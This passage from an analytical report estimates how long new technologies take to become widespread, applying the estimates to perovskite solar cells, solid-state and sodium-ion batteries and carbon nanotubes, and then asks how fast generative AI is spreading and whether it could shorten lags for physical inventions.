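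In general, let s be the chance that a new invention ever succeeds, and F(t) the share of successful inventions that are widespread within t years. The chance that an invention of age a will be widespread by age b is then

s × [F(b) − F(a)] / [1 − s × F(a)]

Here F(17) is 0.057 and F(26) is 0.302, so the formula gives 0.5 × 0.245 / 0.972, or 0.126.

The next table shows how this nine-year chance changes with the reference class and the chance of success. The median delay is 27 years for consumer and end-use products and 43 years for power generation.

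| Chance of ever succeeding | Median lag 27 years | Median lag 32 years | Median lag 43 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 2% | 1% |
| 25% | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 50% | 18% | 13% | 5% |
| 80% | 30% | 21% | 8% |
| 100% | 39% | 26% | 10% |

Both choices greatly affect the answer. A new kind of solar cell, for example, is a way to generate electricity, which suggests using the right-hand column. But if manufacturers can add it to panels that people already buy, it is more like a replacement part, and the left-hand column may be a better guide. The spread of the lags matters less in this case, since raising the standard deviation from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers the answer only from 13% to 12%.

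An older invention has already had more of the time that successful inventions usually need, but it is also more likely to be one that never succeeds. The table is based on a median delay of 32 years and a 50% chance of success at the start.

| Age without widespread use | Chance of ever succeeding | Chance within the next nine years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 5% |
| 17 | 49% | 13% |
| 26 | 41% | 17% |
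| 35 | 29% | 14% |
| 46 | 15% | 8% |

The nine-year chance is between 10% and 17% at any age from 15 to 34 years, so disputes about the date of invention matter less here than in measuring lags.

A calculation based only on age leaves out other evidence, as the last row shows. The silicon solar cell was 46 years old in 2000, so this method would have given it a 15% chance of ever becoming widespread. But panels had fallen to about a seventh of their 1980 price, and Germany had just guaranteed a high price for solar electricity. Anyone who knew those two facts should have put the chance much higher.

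### How many promising inventions succeed?

Estimating a fair failure rate requires a list of inventions drawn up in advance, which the studies of lags lack. *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings* (Ioannidis, 2006) describes such a list from medicine, made up of 101 articles published between 1979 and 1983 in six leading science journals that clearly promised a major new way to treat or prevent disease. By 2003, researchers had tested 27 of these technologies in published randomised trials, and 19 had at least one positive result. Five were in licensed use, and one was in wide use.

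One in 101 probably underestimates the eventual success rate, because some of the others may have needed more time. If medical technologies had the lags assumed above, only 12% to 24% of the eventual successes would have been widespread after 20 to 24 years. One success by 2003 would then suggest four to eight in the end, although a single case is very weak evidence. Medicine does seem to be slow, as *Identifying translational science within the triangle of biomedicine* reports a median wait of 24 years for discoveries that led to a highly cited study in humans.

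The success rate was much higher for the 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as "very likely" by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to judge the list, and they rated about 45% of the forecasts as having come true. These included business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, but not human hibernation or excavation with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication came true.

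This list gives some support for estimating an even chance of success, but many of its entries were broad goals rather than particular devices, and some technologies on it, such as lasers, already worked in 1967. Muehlhauser (2016) also notes in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that some forecasts were too vague to judge reliably. Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected 90% to 95% of these "very likely" innovations to succeed, but about half failed.

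Astebro (1998) surveyed 1,095 independent inventors for *Basic statistics on the success rate and profits for independent inventors* and found that 6.5% of their inventions reached the market. Inventions from established firms were four to eight times as likely to do so, which implies a rate of 26% to 52%. These rates measure only whether an invention went on sale, and many products that do never become common.

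An even chance is therefore too high an estimate for a newly published laboratory result, but it may be too low for an invention that several large companies are already preparing to manufacture.

### Three technologies in 2026

Perovskite solar cells, solid-state batteries and sodium-ion batteries have all moved some way beyond the laboratory. Alexander King's examples of materials that reached the market quickly suggest asking whether manufacturers can make each one on existing production lines and sell it to existing customers.

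| Technology | Existing production lines? | Existing customers? |
|---|---|---|
| Perovskite solar cells | partly, if added to silicon panels | yes, if they last long enough |
| Solid-state batteries | only in part | yes, but at a high price at first |
| Sodium-ion batteries | mostly | yes, if they are cheaper than lithium-ion |

#### Perovskite solar cells

Perovskites are materials with a particular crystal structure. Some absorb light so strongly that a very thin layer is enough for a solar cell. Japanese researchers made the first perovskite solar cell in 2009, so the technology is 17 years old, as in the worked example. In 2014 the British company Oxford Photovoltaics predicted that it would have commercial cells within four years, according to Heatmap's *The Next Big Thing in Solar Technology Is Back* (2026). The company shipped its first commercial panels in 2024.

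The main obstacle was durability, because perovskites break down quickly when exposed to moisture, heat and light. Many early efficiency records also came from tiny cells, but scaling up is now much less of a problem. Joule Post's *Perovskite Solar Module Efficiency Hits 19.6% as UtmoLight and UNSW Scale Up* (2026) reports that a 2.81-square-metre panel reached 19.6% efficiency. Earlier in the year, the same partners had reached 23.5% on a panel with about one-thirtieth of the area.

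Meanwhile, the price of silicon panels has fallen by about 80% since the excitement of 2014, so a panel made only of perovskite offers little to the owner of an ordinary roof. Manufacturers are aiming their first products at places where silicon panels are too heavy or too rigid. The Japanese company Sekisui Chemical has begun selling flexible films for weak roofs, and Panasonic started selling glass-based products in September 2026, according to Move the Needle's *Perovskite solar films move towards commercial roofs and windows* (2026). These customers may keep manufacturers in business without requiring a cheap product, as oil platforms did in the 1970s.

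Adding a perovskite layer to a silicon panel is a more direct route to a large market. The perovskite captures more of the energy in blue light, much of which silicon turns into heat. Solar companies could keep most of their factories and sell to the same customers. But the new layer would have to last about as long as the 25-year warranties on silicon panels.

Scott Graybeal, who runs the American perovskite company Caelux, predicts that every solar panel will contain perovskite in the 2030s (Norman, 2026, *Every module will have perovskite in the 2030s*). That is far more optimistic than past lags suggest. Even if perovskites now have an 80% chance of eventual success, the method above gives them only about a one-in-three chance of being widespread by the end of 2039, and "widespread" here means only a fifth of peak use.

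Counting from the first sale leads to a similarly cautious forecast. The period from 2024 to 2035 is 11 years, and only two of the 13 technologies in the reference class, the video recorder and the British gas-and-steam power station, became widespread that soon after their first sale.

#### Solid-state batteries

A solid-state battery replaces the flammable liquid electrolyte of a lithium-ion cell with a solid. Developers hope this will make batteries safer and give cars a longer range. The invention is hard to date because the name covers several designs. Rachid Yazami was testing lithium cells with a solid polymer in the early 1980s. Batteries with polymer electrolytes are on sale, but they have to run at about 60 to 90°C. The most promising designs use a rigid electrolyte and are still prototypes, according to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026).

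Carmakers would gladly buy a safer battery with more range, so demand is not the main problem. The cells are harder and more expensive to make than ordinary ones, and the battery pack has to keep them under higher pressure. LG Energy Solution, a large Korean manufacturer, expects the cells to reach smartphones a decade before cars, because large cells are harder to make.

Companies have announced many launch dates for solid-state batteries. Samsung SDI plans to start mass production in the second half of 2027 (Gasgoo, *Samsung SDI to Start Mass Production of All-Solid-State Batteries in 2027*, 2026). BYD plans to sell its first solid-state car from 2027 and Toyota by 2028. But Hawkins compared the claims of five leading programmes in *Solid-State Production Timelines* (2026) and observed that such dates "keep moving".

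The Chinese government wants the first large-scale use of solid-state batteries by 2030, but Robin Zeng, the chairman of CATL, the largest battery maker, is more cautious. He rates the technology at four on a scale where nine means ready for production in vehicles. Popa (2026), in *China wants solid-state batteries in use by 2030*, reports that Zeng also sees very little chance of a million cars using it before 2030. CATL has a large lithium-ion business to protect, but it is also developing solid-state cells and plans limited production in 2027.

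Even a million cars with 60-kilowatt-hour batteries would need only 60 gigawatt-hours, about 2% of what the IEA expects electric vehicles to use in 2030. New battery factories can also take more than five years to approach full output, so a plant that opens in 2027 may not get there until after 2032. The IEA expects solid-state batteries to remain limited to expensive cars until the first half of the 2030s. Widespread use by 2035 therefore looks less likely than the 10% to 17% chance suggested by the technology's age alone.

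#### Sodium-ion batteries

A sodium-ion battery works like a lithium-ion one but moves sodium, which is much more abundant. In 2000, Jeff Dahn, who had earlier worked on graphite at Moli Energy, and a colleague showed that hard carbon, a disordered form of carbon, could store sodium well. Counting from 2000, the technology is 26 years old, and the method above gives it a 17% chance of widespread use by 2035.

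Sodium-ion batteries are already on sale, and manufacturers can make them with much the same coating and winding equipment as lithium-ion cells. The first electric car to use one appeared in China in late 2023. Joule Post's *Sodium-Ion Batteries Hit 175 Wh/kg and 10,000 Cycles* (2026) describes the Changan Nevo A06 as the first mass-produced passenger car with such a battery. CATL, which supplies the battery, planned to put sodium-ion batteries in 10,000 to 20,000 vehicles in 2026 (Li, *CATL turns sodium-ion batteries into lithium hedge for EVs and grid storage*, 2026), about a thousandth of the number of electric cars sold in a year. CATL (2026) also expected to have shipped one gigawatt-hour of sodium-ion grid storage by the end of the year.

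Sodium-ion cells have to compete with a good alternative that customers already have. The best store 175 watt-hours per kilogram, compared with 205 for the latest iron-phosphate cells, and at current lithium prices they aren't cheaper. They do work much better in the cold, keeping about 90% of their capacity at −40°C. Otherwise their prospects depend largely on the price of lithium, which more than doubled in the year to early 2026 but was still about 70% below its 2022 peak. For CATL, sodium-ion cells are partly insurance against another rise.

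World capacity to make sodium-ion cells is just over 1% of capacity for lithium-ion cells. If companies build all the projects they have announced for 2030, this will rise to about 7% of committed lithium-ion capacity. Sodium-ion batteries could therefore soon pass Bento and Wilson's low threshold of 2.5% of potential users, but reaching a fifth of the battery market by 2035 would require much faster growth or expensive lithium.

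### Will carbon nanotubes be useful by 2040?

Carbon nanotubes are tiny cylinders of carbon that are extremely strong for their weight. Enthusiasts have suggested using them for a space elevator, a cable reaching from the ground to beyond the orbit of communications satellites. Ben Reinhardt argues in Works in Progress that nanotubes may not be late. Researchers identified their properties in 1991, so if they follow the 40-to-50-year pattern he describes for new materials, they will become widely useful between 2031 and 2041. On this view, the space elevator would not be overdue until about 2040.

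The pattern is based on two successes, carbon fibre and the lithium-ion battery, and leaves out materials that never become widely useful. Aerogels, for example, were invented in 1931 and are still rare 95 years later. Researchers discovered high-temperature superconductors in 1986, so by the same pattern these should become useful between 2026 and 2036. *What's Behind Technological Hype?*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, still listed them as uncommercialised in 2019.

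If nanotubes had an even chance of success in 1991, the method above gives them, 35 years later, a 29% chance of ever becoming widespread and a 20% chance of doing so by 2041. If they started with a 10% chance, those figures fall to 4% and 3%. The essay's dates are reasonable estimates of when nanotubes might succeed if they do, but they don't indicate how likely nanotubes are to succeed.

To make a strong cable, someone would first have to make longer nanotubes. It is hard to grow them beyond a few centimetres because they tangle and become more vulnerable to impurities as they grow. Communications satellites orbit at about 36,000 kilometres, so a cable reaching them would have to be nearly a billion times as long as a five-centimetre tube. Manufacturers could spin short tubes into a thread, like cotton, but the thread would be much weaker than the individual tubes because the tubes can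 slide past one another.

Nanotubes would also need customers who pay for longer and purer tubes in the meantime. Battery makers already mix nanotube powder into electrodes to improve conductivity, but that doesn't require long tubes. In 2001 the US National Science Foundation forecast a trillion-dollar market for nanotechnology by 2015. That forecast covered much more than nanotubes, but in 2019 the market for nanotubes and graphene (single sheets of carbon) was far below $5 billion and barely growing, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Golfers bought carbon fibre while manufacturers were still improving it, but long nanotubes don't yet have a comparable market.

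## What do these delays imply for the spread of artificial intelligence?

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) use histories like these to argue about how fast AI will spread and whether it will shorten the delays for physical inventions such as batteries. People have taken up AI chatbots much faster than they took up any of the four technologies, but their measured effect on output is still small. AI already speeds up the search for new materials, but much of the delay in the four histories came after inventors had found what they were looking for.

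### Why AI might spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case that AI will spread slowly in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They expect AI to be as important as electricity, but think its main effects will take decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a detailed discussion of the essay, explains the four stages of the process it describes. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms choose to use the products, and organisations then change their procedures, rules and habits.

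Later stages also hold back earlier ones, because developers often need experience from real use to improve a product. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player within hours, whereas self-driving cars have taken about two decades, largely because they have to learn on real roads. Tests before release can also mislead. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

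In a later essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's effects will be gradual even if its abilities keep improving rapidly, because many of the obstacles lie outside the technology. Their example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious.

The usual historical precedent is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David compared in a 1990 paper with the spread of computers. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. At first, owners replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved little energy. The large gains came only when each machine had its own motor and owners could rearrange the factory around the work.

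Industrial dynamos (electric generators) appeared in the 1870s, but electric lighting and motors were not halfway to full adoption until the 1920s. Productivity growth then sped up in 13 of the 14 main branches of American manufacturing. David, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *the dynamo the computer and chatgpt*, blames the delay largely on the "unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Electric cars now face the same obstacle in replacing cars that still work.

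The comparison with factory electrification fits AI only in part. Firms don't have to replace their buildings to use a chatbot, but they may have to reorganise how they divide up and check work. There is some sign that most haven't yet. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which frequent users of AI said they spent less time searching and writing, while most noticed no change in collaboration or mental effort. This seems similar to what happened when factories installed electric motors but kept their old drive shafts.

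Economists call inventions like electricity general-purpose technologies. They keep improving, spread into many different uses, and deliver their full benefits only when people develop other inventions and skills to go with them. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, argue that the need for these other inventions and skills makes such technologies unusually slow. They point out that transistors reached hearing aids and computers within a decade but telephone networks much later, although Bell had developed them with telephones in mind. AT&T did not put its first regular electronic exchange into service until 1965, 18 years after the transistor was invented.

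A general-purpose technology spreads at different speeds in different uses. AI may be adopted quickly in programming and slowly in medicine, just as transistors reached hearing aids long before they reached most telephone exchanges. The few past successes are also a weak basis for predicting how long AI will take. Almost every list of general-purpose technologies includes the steam engine, electricity and computing, but historians disagree about the rest.

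### Why AI might spread quickly

People can use AI chatbots on phones and computers they already own, and many chatbots are free to try. None of the four technologies had this advantage. LED bulbs fitted existing sockets, but households still had to buy each bulb. AI companies have to build data centres, but their users don't have to wait for a new device or install anything.

OpenAI's ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025, according to figures the company's chief executive gave in a speech recorded in Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the company's total as 1.2 billion users, about a seventh of the world's population.

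Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people a new ability overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. In 2025 they reported that almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" model, which reasons at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used such models on any given day. A survey of American doctors found that 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor also dismissed a popular chart that showed ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months. They argued that most of those users were curious early adopters, and that the number had only doubled a year later.

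Two of these examples now look weaker. The number of weekly users has grown about sixfold since that slowdown. Narayanan and Kapoor noted that use of thinking models also rose sharply when OpenAI released GPT-5, which switches to them automatically. OpenAI made this change for all its users at once, whereas each factory owner had to rebuild their factory to benefit fully from electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster, but they may be underestimating the effect.

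Second Thoughts suggests two more reasons to expect AI to spread quickly. A sufficiently capable AI might adapt to an existing job, so firms wouldn't have to reorganise first. And if established firms are slow to adopt AI, new firms without old habits could take their customers, much as Texas Instruments and Fairchild outgrew most of the tube makers in semiconductors.

Another critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, disputes the choice of reference class. It argues that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but that this doesn't mean AI belongs with earlier technologies. The objection is fair, since the start of an S-curve reveals little about what comes later. Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that even an AI that improves its own design would face external limits, such as regulation, legal liability and the cost of experimenting on people. They admit, however, that they are more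 likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself.

Those limits differ between industries. A software company can test a new program in minutes and withdraw it if it fails, so they do little to protect it from faster competitors. A drug company has to wait for patients to get better or worse, however quickly AI designs the drug.

### Trying AI, using it regularly and producing more

The table combines several American surveys that now make it possible to separate these. The first row comes from the Pew Research Center, as reported in Windows Report's *AI Goes Mainstream as 49% of U.S. Adults Use Chatbots*. The row on near-daily use comes from Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, which describes polling by the research organisation Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos.

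The other rows come from a survey of adults aged 18 to 64 run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. They published the 2024 results in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, and Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*, reports the later ones. (Generative AI is AI that produces text, images or computer code.)

| Measure (United States) | Earlier | Latest |
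|---|---|---|
| Adults who use AI chatbots | 33%, a year before | 49% |
| Employed adults who use generative AI for work | 40.7%, November 2025 | 45.2%, May 2026 |
| Adults who use AI at least six days a week | 8%, March 2026 | 19%, August 2026 |
| Share of work hours in which people use generative AI | 1–7%, late 2024 | 6.3%, May 2026 |
| Work time saved, by workers' own estimates | 1.4%, late 2024 | 2.2%, May 2026 |

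About half of American adults use AI, but fewer than a fifth use it nearly every day, and only about a sixteenth of working time involves it. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) cites a study by Gallup and two partners in which 28% of employees used AI at work at least weekly. Bick, Blandin and Deming had found 27% in late 2024. The two surveys use different samples and questions, so the one-point difference is not a reliable measure of growth in weekly use. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog, all the measures of use at work in Bick, Blandin and Deming's data have risen steadily.

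Near-daily use is growing fastest. A logistic curve through the two figures in the table, with a ceiling of 100%, would pass 50% in spring 2027. But the same kind of curve greatly overestimated how many American homes would use mostly LEDs by 2024. Two polls a few months apart are even weaker evidence, and nobody knows what share of adults will ever want to use AI every day.

AI already has a very wide range of uses. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that at least one in five workers use it in 80% of occupations and for 40% of job tasks. By contrast, four years after the transistor reached the market, it was still used mainly in hearing aids, portable radios and military equipment. In most of those occupations and tasks, though, fewer than half of workers use AI. Whether AI could in principle help with someone's work explains only about half of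 the differences in who uses it. Some people adopt it for many more tasks than colleagues who do similar work.

The effect on output is the hardest to measure. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor used an August 2024 estimate that people used generative AI in 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, which would raise labour productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%. Those figures imply a 25% gain for each hour of AI use. On the same assumption, the 6.3% of work hours in May 2026 would raise productivity by about 1.6%, nearly twice the top of the earlier range. Workers themselves estimate a gain of 2.2%.

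Neither figure shows that firms produced more. Workers may misjudge how much time they save, or spend it on something other than extra work. The surveys can also miss some of AI's contribution. If someone spends ten minutes giving a task to an AI agent, which then works alone for a day, a survey of people's working hours would record only the ten minutes.

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *Mind the Gap* that industries that used more AI had faster productivity growth in recent years, in both the United States and Europe. They found no clear link between AI use and changes in employment. They don't claim that AI caused the faster growth. Industries that were already improving quickly may also be quicker to try new software. So far, the evidence on output fits both a slow diffusion like electricity's and the early part of a much faster one.

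### Which year should start the clock?

People who claim that AI is spreading at record speed usually count from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* does this, and counts personal computer adoption from the release of the IBM PC in August 1981. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years, compared with 20% who used personal computers within three. The comparison is consistent in that both dates mark the release of a first mass-market product, but neither product was the first of its kind. The table gives other possible starting dates for AI.

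| Start | Year | Years until 40% of American adults used generative AI (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, an early neural network that learned from examples | 1958 | 66 |
| Transformer, the design on which today's chatbots are based | 2017 | 7 |
| OpenAI begins to offer access to its GPT-3 model | 2020 | 4 |
| ChatGPT | 2022 | 2 |

By the definitions in this report, the invention is closest to the transformer of 2017, and market introduction to GPT-3 in 2020. A lag of seven years from invention to use by 40% of adults is far shorter than any in Gross and colleagues' sample, where the shortest was 20. (They measured use against its eventual peak, which nobody yet knows for AI.)

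The perceptron is more like the early glowing crystals in the history of the LED. It learned by adjusting the strength of its connections, as modern systems do, but building a chatbot also required new training methods and far more computing power, and much of the 66-year wait was for cheaper chips.

AI reached users faster than the personal computer did, even with different starting dates. Several companies were selling ready-made personal computers in 1977. Counting from then, computers took about seven years to reach 20% of adults, while generative AI took four years from GPT-3 to reach 40%. Narayanan and Kapoor make a better objection, that the comparison ignores cost and hours of use. They suggest that AI may have spread more slowly if measured by hours. Someone who paid for a computer in 1984 had made a much larger commitment than someone who asks a free chatbot an occasional question.

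The starting date matters more for the comparison with electricity. Large productivity gains in factories came about 50 years after the first industrial dynamos. Adding 50 years to 2022 gives 2072, but adding them to 1958 gives 2008. The dynamo was already a useful product in the 1870s, so 2020 or 2022 is the fairer match. Even then, the analogy gives a date only if firms need as long to reorganise around software as they did to replace factories, and the two sides disagree about whether they will.

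### Could AI shorten the lag for physical inventions?

New materials and molecules are the clearest test, because AI can search far more candidates than any laboratory could make. In January 2025, Microsoft researchers published MatterGen, a model that proposes crystals with requested properties. They made one of the proposed crystals in a laboratory, and its resistance to compression was within 20% of the target.

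The same year, Chibueze Amanchukwu's group at the University of Chicago used AI to look for better electrolytes for a type of lithium-metal battery. The group gave the model results for only 58 electrolytes and repeatedly used it to choose which of about a million candidates to test next. After about 70 more tests, the group had four solvents that performed about as well as the best ones already known.

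Progress in protein design has been similar. In 2025 the American company Chai Discovery tested up to 20 AI-designed antibodies against each of 52 targets. For half of the targets, at least one antibody attached as intended. The work took about two weeks.

All three projects ended with laboratory samples. An antibody that binds its target still has to prove safe and effective in patients, and a solvent that works in small test cells must also work in millions of large ones. Ben Reinhardt, who described the difficulties of scale-up in Works in Progress, told a conference that "discovery is not the bottleneck", according to Science|Business.

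The four histories support Reinhardt only in part. Discovery was the bottleneck for LED lighting until 1993. If an AI had suggested in 1975 that hydrogen was disabling the magnesium in gallium nitride, it might have saved years. A good search tool could also have led Akira Yoshino to John Goodenough's paper on cobalt oxide sooner.

But better search would have done little for solar cells after 1985, when the main obstacle was the tiny market. The table lists judgements of how much AI could shorten each stage.

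| Stage | Could AI shorten it? | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to try | a great deal | making and measuring samples |
| Developing a factory process | partly | pilot plants, and faults that appear only in large batches |
| Testing and certification | partly | years of service that cautious customers want to see |
| Building factories | a little | finance, permits, construction |
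| Winning buyers | a little | high early prices, existing equipment that still works |

Models can speed up some testing. In 2019, researchers at Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute showed that a model could use data from a lithium-ion cell's first 100 cycles to predict how many times it could be recharged, with an average error of about 9%. Many of the cells lasted for hundreds more cycles. But a model can learn only from failures that someone has already seen, so it is less reliable for a new material, which may fail in a new way.

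The median time to widespread use was 32 years for the 13 technologies that Gross and colleagues studied. If AI had halved the time from invention to market for each of them and changed nothing else, the median would have fallen to about 26 years. If it had cut that time by nine-tenths, the median would still have been about 17 years. These rough figures probably overstate the effect of faster discovery, because the years before market introduction also include building factories, testing and waiting for regulators.

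Faster discovery could lengthen the measured lag between invention and mass adoption. If AI brings an invention forward by ten years but the factories and buyers arrive only five years sooner, people get the product earlier, but the lag grows by five years. A forecaster who sees many new materials being discovered should therefore not assume that each will reach the market faster than usual.

A good reply to Reinhardt is that developers can use AI to screen materials for ease of manufacture as well as performance. A manufacturer's short review ruled out most of the lamp materials that Alexander King's institute was considering, and an AI given the manufacturer's knowledge could have applied the same test to thousands of candidates before anyone made them.

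That knowledge is hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that much valuable know-how is a trade secret or exists only in the habits of experienced staff, so AI can't learn it from published papers. Manufacturers could train AI on their own records, which would favour companies that already have factories, such as CATL in batteries. These companies would gain most from materials that work with their existing production lines, since other materials would require someone to finance and build a new kind of factory first.
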